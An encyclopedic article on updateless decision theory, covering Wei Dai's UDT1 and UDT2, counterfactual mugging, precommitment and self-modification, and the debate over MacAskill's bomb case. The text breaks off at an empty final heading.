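# Updateless decision theory (UDT1 and UDT2): precommitment, self-modification and bargaining

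## What updateless decision theory is

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, proposed in August 2009. On most theories, an agent revises its probabilities in light of what it observes and then picks the act that looks best. A UDT agent instead picks the way of responding to its observations that looks best by the probabilities it held before it observed anything. It then responds that way, even if what it has observed shows that doing so will cost it money and gain it nothing.

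This usually makes no difference, since someone planning ahead would usually plan to act on whatever they learn. The two procedures differ mainly when somebody has predicted the agent's response and acted on the prediction. Ordinary agents then often wish they could commit themselves in advance, and much of UDT's appeal is that a UDT agent should have no such wish. How much of that appeal survives is open to dispute, especially when two UDT agents bargain with each other. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track.

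### Expected utility and two ways of judging an act

A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a $20 ticket has a 0.3 chance of paying $100, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to the agent. Buying the ticket leaves the agent either $80 better off or $20 worse off, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × (−20) = 10. Not buying has an expected utility of 0, so the agent buys.

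The calculation is easy here because buying the ticket has no bearing on whether it wins. It is harder in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. The problem involves a predictor, usually called Omega, that is reliable and truthful and has no purpose except to set problems. Omega shows the agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time.

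Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act using the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs it. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so that act is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential agent takes only the closed box.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act only by what it causes. The agent's choice can't change whether the million is in the closed box. If the chance that the box is full is *p*, taking the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, which is more for any *p*. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes, and nearly always gets $1,000.

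Neither theory is generally accepted. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe CDT as the academic standard and repeat David Lewis's complaint that evidential reasoning amounts to managing the news. On his view, the agent picks an act because it would be a good sign, even though the act does not cause the outcome it indicates. UDT arose partly from this dispute, but it mainly addresses a flaw that CDT and EDT share.

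### Wanting to stop one's later self

That fault is dynamic inconsistency. A theory is dynamically inconsistent if an agent following it, given the chance to commit early, would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will later make. Such an agent would pay money now to prevent its own later choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the opposite ideal, that a plan is rational to choose exactly when each of its steps will be rational to carry out.

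People often break this rule. The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but clearly prefers the $200 when both dates are a year away. The same person sets an early alarm in the evening and turns it off in the morning. Here the preferences themselves change as the reward gets closer.

A causal agent can have the same problem even if its preferences never change. On the evening before Omega makes its prediction, the agent's character can still affect what Omega will predict. The agent can expect $990,000 if a device forces it to take only the closed box and $11,000 otherwise, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the device. The next day, with the money already in place, it would pay up to $1,000 to have the device removed. It wants money just as much as before, but it now calculates the effects of its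 actions from a later time, when it can no longer affect the prediction.

EDT avoids this reversal in Newcomb's problem but not in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which Omega asks the agent for $100 after the agent loses a coin toss. An evidential agent refuses to pay, even though it would have agreed to pay before it saw the coin.

The first of two possible remedies is precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act one might not choose when the time comes. The agent has to foresee the situation and have a way to bind itself, such as a contract with a ruinous penalty. If a predictor is involved, the commitment also has to be in place before the prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher whose own theory is discussed below, called the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best" in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009).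 An agent with a better way of choosing would get the same benefit without having to bind itself.

Self-modification means that an agent replaces its own decision procedure with another program. Nothing outside the agent has to bind it, but it needs access to its own code and enough skill to write a successor it can trust. Humans have very little of either. Self-modification is more plausible for AI systems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent would survive self-modification, partly because he expects powerful systems to be able to access their own code or neural weights. The LessWrong wiki gives self-modification as a reason to care about dynamic inconsistency, because an inconsistent AI has an incentive to rewrite itself, which is risky.

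Soares and Fallenstein show why self-repair would not be enough to fix a causal agent, however clever it is. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. At time 1, a causal agent may rewrite itself. At time 2, somebody copies it. At time 3, each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 the copies play each other.

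At time 1 the agent sees that both copies will inherit any change it makes to itself. If it changes nothing, both will defect and get 1, so it rewrites itself to cooperate and gets 2. If it misses that chance, each copy has what looks like the same option at time 3 but refuses it, because it can't affect the other copy's move and defecting scores one point more whatever that move is. Its causal reasoning leaves out the fact that the copies are identical and so will certainly make the same decision.

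So a causal agent would rewrite itself to handle predictions that depend on what it does after the rewriting, but the new program would still fail when the prediction was based on an earlier version of the agent. In the discussion under Dai's original post, one commenter imagined such an AI doing well on Newcomb's problem in general but getting only the $1,000 whenever the problem dates from before midnight on October 15, 2060.

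The remaining weakness could be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has a copy of an AI's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI has a chance to make itself unable to pay. An AI that follows causal decision theory declines, because it thinks the blackmailer's prediction depends on its old code, which it can no longer influence, and if the demand is coming anyway, it would rather be able to pay. On one way of modeling the causal relations, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, since it expects the change to turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million.

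### Judging by the prior

Under UDT, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, without having to bind or modify itself. The LessWrong wiki describes a UDT agent as one that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having had to think of them all beforehand. The agent can work out each commitment when it needs it.

Roughly, a UDT agent follows the policy that has the highest expected utility according to its prior. The prior is the set of weights the agent gives to possible worlds before it observes anything. A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive, such as "if the coin shows heads, pay; if tails, don't."

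A threat shows how choosing a policy differs from picking the best act at each moment. Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Revenge would now take effort and gain her nothing, so a causal reasoner would let it go, and standard game theory rules out her threat because a rational person would not carry it out. But following through may still be the better policy when judged from before the theft, provided that Bob seldom steals from people who have that policy, since Alice then keeps her property and rarely has to take revenge. Bob can reason the same way and might adopt the policy of stealing no matter what Alice threatens, which is where much of UDT's trouble with bargaining begins.

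Soares and Fallenstein offer a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses among policies can adopt the policy "Find out what is so, then do what is best given that" whenever it is the best one, but an agent that always updates on its observations can't imitate every other policy. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on the prior to measure a policy's success. UDT's critics ask why someone who already knows which way the coin fell should still use that measure.

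The same paper describes another idea behind UDT. When a UDT agent considers an act, it supposes that its decision algorithm gives a certain output and that every other instance of the algorithm therefore does too. In the game between copies, it compares two worlds, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. It cooperates for purely selfish reasons, whether it decides at time 1 or time 4.

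### Uncertainty about mathematics

To do this, an agent has to reason about what follows from its algorithm giving one output rather than another, before it has finished running the algorithm. This involves logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not yet computed. The standard example is whether the millionth digit of pi is odd. The definition of pi settles the answer, so textbook probability theory, which assumes a reasoner who sees every consequence of what it knows, allows only a probability of 0 or 1. Yet a person without a computer would sensibly assign a probability of 1/2.

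Logical uncertainty can also link distant things. Yudkowsky gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Someone who knows how each is built but hasn't done the multiplication can learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088 and conclude that the one on Venus shows the same, though no signal has passed between them. UDT needs the same kind of inference when an agent asks what its own choice implies about a copy of itself, or about Omega's simulation of it.

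Nobody had a satisfactory theory of such inferences in 2009. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives the agent a "mathematical intuition" module that supplies the probabilities, but doesn't explain how the module works. Several later difficulties stem from that gap. For example, if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, should the agent disregard the digit after computing it, as it would disregard the result of a coin toss?

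### Where the theory came from

Dai published his post on August 13, 2009, on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had started earlier that year. Its members had been arguing for months about Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" (TDT), which he had mentioned but not published. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon, and tried to put together an alternative from ideas already circulating on the forum and some of his own.

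In the post, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI, or more exactly an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code, S, and a string of data, X, that holds all its memories and sensations. It has to return an output, Y. "Run S" doesn't answer how to choose Y, because the question is what S should be. Dai then treats each possible world as a program that calls S at some point as it runs. Choosing Y determines what all these world programs get back when they call S with X.

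This framing turns "who else is deciding as I am?" into a mathematical question about programs. It is unclear how the framing applies to humans, since they can't read their own source code, and Dai still listed this among the open problems in 2023.

The idea of not updating came largely from Vladimir Nesov, another member of the forum, who had published counterfactual mugging in March 2009 and had been urging that agents choose whole strategies. Dai credited him with the idea, and Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* names the two men as co-inventors. Soares and Fallenstein mention similar ideas from two academic philosophers. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for making decisions by choosing a policy, and in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure much like Dai's.

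Yudkowsky responded within a week with an outline of TDT, and a full paper followed in 2010. A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs, so it takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its copy. But it still updates on what it sees, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem his theory left open.

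Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is closely related to UDT. An FDT agent chooses as though it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision process computes. Dai calls FDT a variant of UDT, but according to Soares, Dai does not endorse FDT's method of working out consequences, which relies on something like causal graphs.

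UDT has three main versions. UDT1, from the post of August 2009, picks the output that looks best under the prior for the one input the agent has received. UDT1.1, which Dai published in February 2010 to fix a flaw in UDT1, picks a whole policy and then applies it to the input. UDT2 picks a program for the agent to turn into and when to make the change. Dai described UDT2 on a private mailing list on January 25, 2011, and reposted the message in May 2019 as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, remarking that he was "not very happy with it".

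UDT1.1 counts as a repair to UDT1, so "the first and second versions" usually means UDT1 and UDT2. Dai paired the two in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), where he suspected that both were wrong.

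## Counterfactual mugging and UDT1

Dai's first worked example for UDT1 was the puzzle from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. The agent first hears of all this when Omega appears, reports that the coin landed heads and asks for the money. (In Nesov's version the request comes on tails. Dai swapped the two sides when he wrote the problem as a program.)

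Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 more than being someone who refuses, but after heads, paying just loses $100. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying anyway: Omega is honest, the deal will never recur, and even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them. An agent that knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, but here the agent had no warning. Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the money is an example of winning.

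People's intuitions depend on how the problem is presented. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry, Yudkowsky argued that most people agree to pay if Omega is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers. One commenter on Nesov's post gave an everyday version. Two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and your friend Bob buys one for you for $100 while you are out. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But they may also pay to protect the friendship or because they want Bob to do the same again, and neither reason applies to Omega.

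### How UDT1 chooses

Besides its source code S, input X and output Y, a UDT1 agent has a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, which are the worlds it cares about. An execution history is a full record of what one of these programs does when it runs. The agent's utility function, U, applies to a whole list of histories, E = ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, one for each program.

Dai calls the effects of Y on the programs that call S the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences of Y are broader, because a world may contain a different program that always returns the same answer as S, or the first bit of that answer, and the choice of Y also determines what that program returns. Omega's prediction can depend on the agent's choice in this way even if Omega never runs S.

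The agent usually can't trace all these consequences, so it relies on its mathematical intuition, M, to give them probabilities. A short formal note by McAllister, *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the whole procedure into one formula:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every E the agent thinks possible.

Here M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the worlds would run exactly as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. U(E) is the value the agent places on the worlds running that way. The agent computes the sum for each available output Y and returns the one with the highest sum.

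The formula has no separate symbol for the prior. When the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, Dai splits U into a weight for each program and a utility for that program's history, and the weights serve as the prior. Preferences can also be more general. For example, an agent might want a certain species to survive in at least one world, and no set of separate weights would capture that. In both cases, any weights are part of U, which describes what the agent cares about, while M estimates only what would follow from each output.

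### The mugging as a program

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging takes the coin toss result as input and starts the AI with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it runs a routine that predicts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The AI gives heads and tails a weight of one half each and values every dollar equally. With a perfect predictor, the results are as follows.

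| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

In McAllister's notation, if Y is "give $100", M assigns probability 1 to the list of histories in which the AI ends with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails. U assigns that list a value of 5,050, so the AI pays.

The predictor can be much weaker than this. Let *a* be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S would pay, and *b* the probability that it predicts payment if S would refuse. Paying is then worth

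0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*a*) = 50 + 5,000*a*,

and refusing is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000*b*) = 100 + 5,000*b*.

Paying is better when 5,000(*a* − *b*) is more than 50, so *a* − *b* must be more than 0.01, the ratio of the payment to the prize. Paying therefore has to raise the chance of a favorable prediction by more than one percentage point. If Omega is equally good at recognizing payers and refusers, it only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time. If it asked for $5,000 instead, it would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

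Omega's overall record can be a poor guide to how far its prediction depends on the agent's output, which is what matters to a UDT1 agent. Suppose 90% of people would refuse and Omega predicts refusal for everyone. Omega is right 90% of the time, but *a* and *b* are both 0, so a UDT1 agent that knows this keeps its money. The result also assumes that the agent values money linearly. If ending up with nothing would be a disaster for the agent, it may refuse for that reason and still be following UDT1.

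### Where updating would come in

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong member AlephNeil, compares UDT with the usual procedure. Ordinarily, an agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of what it has observed given that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A UDT agent skips this step.

In the mugging, let *w* be the weight on tails, and suppose Omega is perfect. Paying is better if 10,000*w* is more than 100(1 − *w*), which means *w* must exceed 1/101, or just under 1%. The prior sets *w* to 0.5, so an agent that uses it pays. An agent that updates after seeing heads sets *w* to 0 and keeps the $100. The two agents disagree only about which *w* to use, since they agree about how the coin landed and what the payment will do.

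In most situations, UDT1 makes the same choice as an agent that updates, even though it does not update. Suppose an agent sees rain and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The world programs that describe dry days never call S with the input "rain", and nothing in them depends on what S would return for that input. They therefore add the same amount to the value of taking the umbrella and to the value of leaving it, so the agent can ignore them. An updating agent would set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest, which multiplies the remaining value of each option by the same number and leaves the best option unchanged.

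The tails world in the mugging never calls S with the input "heads" either, so an updating agent discards it along with the dry days. UDT1 keeps that world in the calculation because Omega's prediction there depends on what S would return on "heads", and the $10,000 depends on the prediction. AlephNeil suggests treating the prediction as a choice made by the agent itself, with the same information. In effect, the agent in the tails world sees the word "heads", has to say whether it would pay, and gets $10,000 if it says yes. If the agent can't tell this situation from the one where the coin really landed heads, it has an obvious reason to say yes in both.

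For this result, the agent must not update on the coin, and it must regard the prediction as depending on its choice. Footnotes to *Updateless Decision Theory* separate these requirements by varying when someone asks the agent to commit itself. In these scenarios, Omega bases its prediction on a detailed scan of the agent.

| When the agent must decide | Causal agent | Evidential agent | UDT1 agent |
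|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega scans it | Agrees to pay | Agrees to pay | Agrees to pay |
| After the scan, before it sees the coin | Refuses | Agrees to pay | Agrees to pay |
| After it sees heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The causal agent stops being willing to pay once the scan is complete, because its choice can no longer cause a different prediction. It hasn't seen the coin yet, so updating on the result isn't the reason. The evidential agent remains willing to pay until it sees heads. It still treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, but by then it gives no weight to the world where the prediction would earn it money. According to the wiki, an agent following either theory may still pay if it thinks it might be the copy in Omega's simulation, since its answer could then bring in the $10,000.

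An agent that updates would still refuse to pay after heads if it chose a policy instead of an act, because it would give tails no weight. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which uses diagrams that include agents' decision rules as well as their decisions, makes the general point that acting as one would ideally have precommitted to act requires both choosing a decision rule and not conditioning on one's observations. The paper therefore prefers the term "updatelessness" to "policy-selection".

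The same structure can arise without a predictor. In a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice has either a high or a low card and may show it to her opponent. She wants to keep a high card secret, but showing a low card looks like the better move. If she shows every low card, her opponent can infer that any card she hides is high. To keep a high card secret, she therefore has to hide low cards too and give up the gain from showing them, even though her card can't be both high and low in the same deal. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging and notes that a UDT agent can keep the secret.

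Updatelessness can also be a reason not to pay. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent thinks beforehand that it will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega gains $4,950(1 − *p*) on average and a policy of refusing gains $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is less than about 0.33. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once it has met Omega, but a UDT1 agent can't, because what it does now determines what it would have earned from No-mega. If it had thought the two equally likely, it would refuse. Whether UDT1 recommends paying therefore depends on the prior, and working out its recommendation in practice requires some view of how common each kind of predictor is.

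### Learning from an urn

Dai's second example shows how an agent that never updates can still learn. A program draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI gives a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that came up. Its goal is to maximize its average score over all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the balls.

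Before the first draw, the best answer is 1/2. Suppose the first ball is red. Four of the nine remaining balls are red, so someone who updates in the usual way now says 4/9. UDT1 gets there by a different route. The AI's input is now the history "red", and only the orders that start with red ever call S with that input. These make up half of all the orders, and the second ball is red in 4/9 of them. If the AI answers *p*, the part of its average score that depends on this answer is

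1/2 × [4/9 × log *p* + 5/9 × log(1 − *p*)].

This is highest when *p* = 4/9. The AI's prior still gives the orders that start with white their original weight, but its answer to "red" doesn't affect its score in them.

Dai prints the results of a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The AI answers 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, then 0 for the last three balls, since no red ones are left. Its total score is log₂(1/252), or about −7.98. It would get the same score for any order, because the 252 possible color sequences are equally likely. An AI that ignored the draws and said 1/2 every time would score −10.

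Evidence thus affects a UDT1 agent's behavior through its input. An agent that receives a different history is choosing an output for a different input, and different worlds depend on that output. In an order that starts with white, nothing depends on what S would have said after red. If Omega had paid out based on a prediction of that answer, the AI might have done better to say something other than 4/9.

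### Doing without the contract

Nesov's contract would be valuable to an evidential agent. Before the toss, the agent knows it will refuse to pay after heads, so it expects to end up with $100. If it signs, it will pay, because losing $100 is better than forfeiting $1,000, so it expects to end up with $5,050. It would therefore give up as much as $4,950 in expected value for the chance to sign. A causal agent would do the same if the offer came before Omega's scan.

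A UDT1 agent gains nothing from the contract, because it will pay anyway. In cases of this kind, it also gains nothing by rewriting itself into a program that pays. Critics dispute whether it is rational to act as if one had made a commitment that one never made, but that is a separate question from whether the agent would want the contract.

A UDT1 agent doesn't need a contract to guard against its own later choice, but a contract can still serve as evidence to others of what it will choose. Suppose Omega can't read the agent's code but can read contracts. Without a contract, the agent's output makes no difference to the prediction, so UDT1 recommends refusing to pay. If the agent signs one, Omega can tell that it will pay, so signing might be worth thousands of dollars.

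In the discussion under his post, Dai considered a simpler rule that would also avoid special exceptions, "do what my creator would want me to do". S imagines that its creator had enough time to write a giant table with the best output for every input, and works out what the table would contain. If the creator finishes the code before Omega makes its prediction, the best output is to pay. If the creator reasons causally and Omega made its prediction before the coding began, the best output is to refuse, because nothing the creator writes can change the prediction. Unlike UDT1, the rule therefore depends on when the creator wrote the code, much as the causal AI that rewrites itself can do so too late to benefit from earlier predictions.

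Nesov later explained the difference by contrasting a commitment made in the past with a strategy coordinated in the present. A commitment requires someone to have existed early enough to affect everything relevant, and to have planned for it in detail. Coordination requires only that the agents facing the decision share some knowledge. In the mugging, the agent who sees heads and the agent who would have seen tails differ only in the result they observe. Each can set that result aside, work out the best joint strategy from the rest of its knowledge, and then use the result to find its own part. They reach the same strategy because they start from the same knowledge, even though at most one of them exists. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory coordinates an agent with its copies in the worlds it still considers possible. Nesov's method extends this to worlds that the agent's observations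 have ruled out.

The two ideas can give different answers because the agents may now know things in common that no earlier self knew, such as a digit of pi that both have since computed. A commitment made before the computation would have treated both values of the digit as possible, but agents coordinating now may take the true value for granted.

*Embedded Agency* observes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, as an ideal Bayesian reasoner can because its prior covers them all by definition. For the mugging, the agent must include worlds with an Omega in its list of world programs and give them some weight. A real agent may meet things it could not have described when it started, and UDT1 doesn't explain what weight it should then act as if it had given them.

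### What Dai left open

*Towards a New Decision Theory* names two major open problems. One is to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. People want health or the company of their friends, for example, and someone would have to specify which patterns in a program's execution history count as those things. If the translation is wrong, the AI will pursue the wrong goal.

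This difficulty comes with a feature Dai wanted in the theory. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes how to design an agent that cares about an external world and not only about its own sensory inputs. UDT1 allows for such an agent because its utility function applies to whole histories. In the mugging, the agent that hands over $100 never sees the $10,000. It pays because it cares about a world from which it will receive no sensory inputs.

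The other problem is logical uncertainty, which Dai leaves to M. He calls even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder. McAllister notes that the formalism doesn't specify how much information M has about the source code of the world programs. M needs only enough to estimate how they would run under each possible output.

The answer to the mugging depends heavily on this missing part. To decide whether to pay, the AI must examine Omega's prediction routine and estimate *a* − *b*. If M treats the prediction as unrelated to the output, *a* equals *b* and a UDT1 agent refuses. With a suitable choice of M, the formula could recommend almost any act. Paying therefore follows from UDT1 together with a particular judgment about how Omega's prediction depends on S, and the theory has no general method for making that judgment.

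Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that nobody had fully formalized UDT. She recommended infra-Bayesianism, a theory she and a colleague developed for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. She said it also solves Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

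## The bomb in the box and the case against acting as if committed

An agent that pays Omega after heads acts as if it had committed to paying, because it would have committed if anyone had offered it the chance before the toss. Many philosophers doubt that this is a reason at all. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Will MacAskill devised a case in which acting on such a reason is far worse for the agent than losing $100. He aimed it at FDT, but UDT gives the same answer, and Abram Demski defended that answer in UDT's terms.

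### A live bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's wording left some doubt about what the predictor was predicting. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Elias Schmied restated the case to remove that doubt.

The agent faces two transparent boxes and must take one. It sees a live bomb in the left box that will burn it to death if it takes that box, and a glitter bomb in the right box that is harmless but will take hours to clean up. Omega, now long dead, predicted what the agent would do on seeing a live bomb in the left box. It put a bomb there if it predicted that the agent would take the right box, and put nothing there if it predicted that the agent would take the left box anyway. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe and nobody will ever predict its choices again, so it has no reputation to protect.

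Suppose the agent would pay $100 (the price of the right box in MacAskill's original) to avoid the glitter and counts burning to death as a $1 billion loss. If the left box is empty, the agent takes it and loses nothing, so the only open question is what it does when it sees a bomb.

| Response to a visible bomb | Chance of seeing one | Loss after seeing one | Expected loss by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
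| Take left | 1 in 10²⁴ | $1 billion | $0.000000000000001 |
| Take right | Almost 1 | $100 | Just under $100 |

Under the prior, a policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of a quadrillionth of a dollar, while a policy of taking the right box has an expected cost of almost $100. An agent that updates on seeing the bomb considers only the third column, where the right box is better. Causal and evidential agents both take the right box, while a UDT agent takes the left one and burns to death.

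This result depends on the numbers. If *e* is Omega's error rate, *D* the loss from death and *c* the cost of the glitter, the left box is better by the prior when *eD* is less than (1 − *e*)*c*. Here *D* must be below about 10²⁶ dollars, and an agent that assigns death a larger loss takes the right box under UDT too. The agent in the table also takes the right box if Omega errs once in a million times, because being ready to take the left box then costs $1,000 on average. The error rate can't be zero either, since an infallible Omega would never show a bomb to an agent that would take the left box.

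UDT's recommendation also depends on exactly what Omega predicts. In the original problem, the predictor simulates the agent, and Dai asked in the discussion under MacAskill's essay what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box, and a real agent that sees a bomb must be facing one of the predictor's rare errors. The prediction then doesn't depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, so UDT recommends the right box.

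Even in Schmied's version, the case differs from counterfactual mugging in that the agent's policy affects how often it sees a bomb. Agents that would take the left box almost never see one. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying Omega has no effect on the coin, so an agent with that policy has to pay half the time.

### Good to be, wrong to do

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. Expected utility is for handling uncertainty, and this agent has none. MacAskill adds that a very similar principle would cover near certainty, in reply to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world.

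He can still admit that some dispositions to act irrationally are worth having. In chess, he points out, checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player will do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. In the same way, a theory can give the standard for a rational act without being the best procedure for an agent to follow. MacAskill would apply causal decision theory to everything one can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act even though a cooperative character is the right one to have, for instance because other people can tell what character one has. These verdicts don't conflict, since one is about an act and the other is about a character.

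Schwarz came to a similar view after refereeing the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, and he published much of his criticism in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, a blackmailer can predict extremely well how people will respond. The victim can protect a ruinous secret with a single payment of $1, and knows they will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT they refuse, because blackmailers seldom approach people who refuse. Schwarz calls this insane because the blackmailer has already approached this victim, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

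An actual commitment would make a difference. In another discussion of Newcomb's problem, Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. Without such binding, the later self still has to decide. That explains why an earlier self would have paid for a binding device, but it is much less clear why the later self should act as if the device existed.

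Defenders often reply that FDT agents end up with more utility. Schwarz says this depends on the comparison. Among agents already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better, but those who refuse may do better over whole lifetimes because they meet fewer blackmailers. He thinks the second comparison answers an engineer's question about which decision rule to build into an agent so that it gets the most utility over its life. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours, but he would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. A causal agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in would also refuse blackmail.

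This redesign works for blackmail, but it changes what the agent values. Schwarz's agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doesn't mind, because he thinks such problems practically never arise.

### The odds behind the problem

Demski replied to MacAskill that UDT has a clear standard of success, which is expected utility according to the prior for the problem. By that standard, the left box is the better choice. MacAskill had already answered a version of this argument, made in a comment on his draft, with an example about sandwiches. Suppose his prior was that he preferred avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. He argued that, judged by his prior, he should choose the avocado sandwich, which is absurd.

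This answer doesn't work for UDT. As Demski pointed out, UDT evaluates policies, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility under the prior than "choose avocado". The agent responds to what it tastes, just as Dai's agent responded to the balls from the urn. So the standard isn't absurd in ordinary cases, but MacAskill can still ask why an agent that knows which world it is in should care about that standard.

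Demski replies that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite process for putting agents into it. In MacAskill's case, that process includes the error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. Demski would judge agents by how well they deal with the whole process, and by that measure agents who would take the left box win easily. This seems right as a way of comparing agents, but a critic can accept it and still say that the agent facing the bomb is asking a different question.

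Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) emphasizes that all but one in a trillion trillion agents with a policy of taking the left box find it empty and survive without paying. Heighn quotes another LessWrong member, Vaniver, who compared the critics' argument to pointing at people who boarded a plane that crashed. Boarding may well have been sensible given the odds. But those passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, whereas the agent can see the bomb. A closer comparison would be a passenger who sees that a wing is missing and boards anyway, because airlines seldom assign broken planes to people who would board them.

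The rarity of the case does give some reason to distrust intuitions about it. Anyone who saw such a bomb in real life, and thought they were about to take the left box, should suspect that they were wrong about Omega or about themselves. The thought experiment stipulates that they are right about Omega, but people may find it hard to set that doubt aside when they imagine the scene.

Some defenders question whether the agent can be sure it is real. A LessWrong member disagreed with Schwarz, arguing that the person facing the blackmailer might be merely hypothetical, and that refusing to pay makes this very likely. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

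Dai took more seriously the related possibility that the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. This led him to concede a point to MacAskill. A person who cares only about "me", whichever of the two that is, can reason as follows. If I am the simulation, I will stop existing as soon as I choose, so my choice doesn't matter to me. If I am real, the left box will kill me. So I should take the right box. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because nothing in the world histories it evaluates marks one person as "me".

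Dai thought that humans plausibly have such values, although it makes little sense to give them to an AI. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to the left box before opening their eyes. Dai agreed, but he wasn't sure how to answer someone who said it was rational for them to take the right box because they hadn't in fact bound themselves.

### Positions between the two sides

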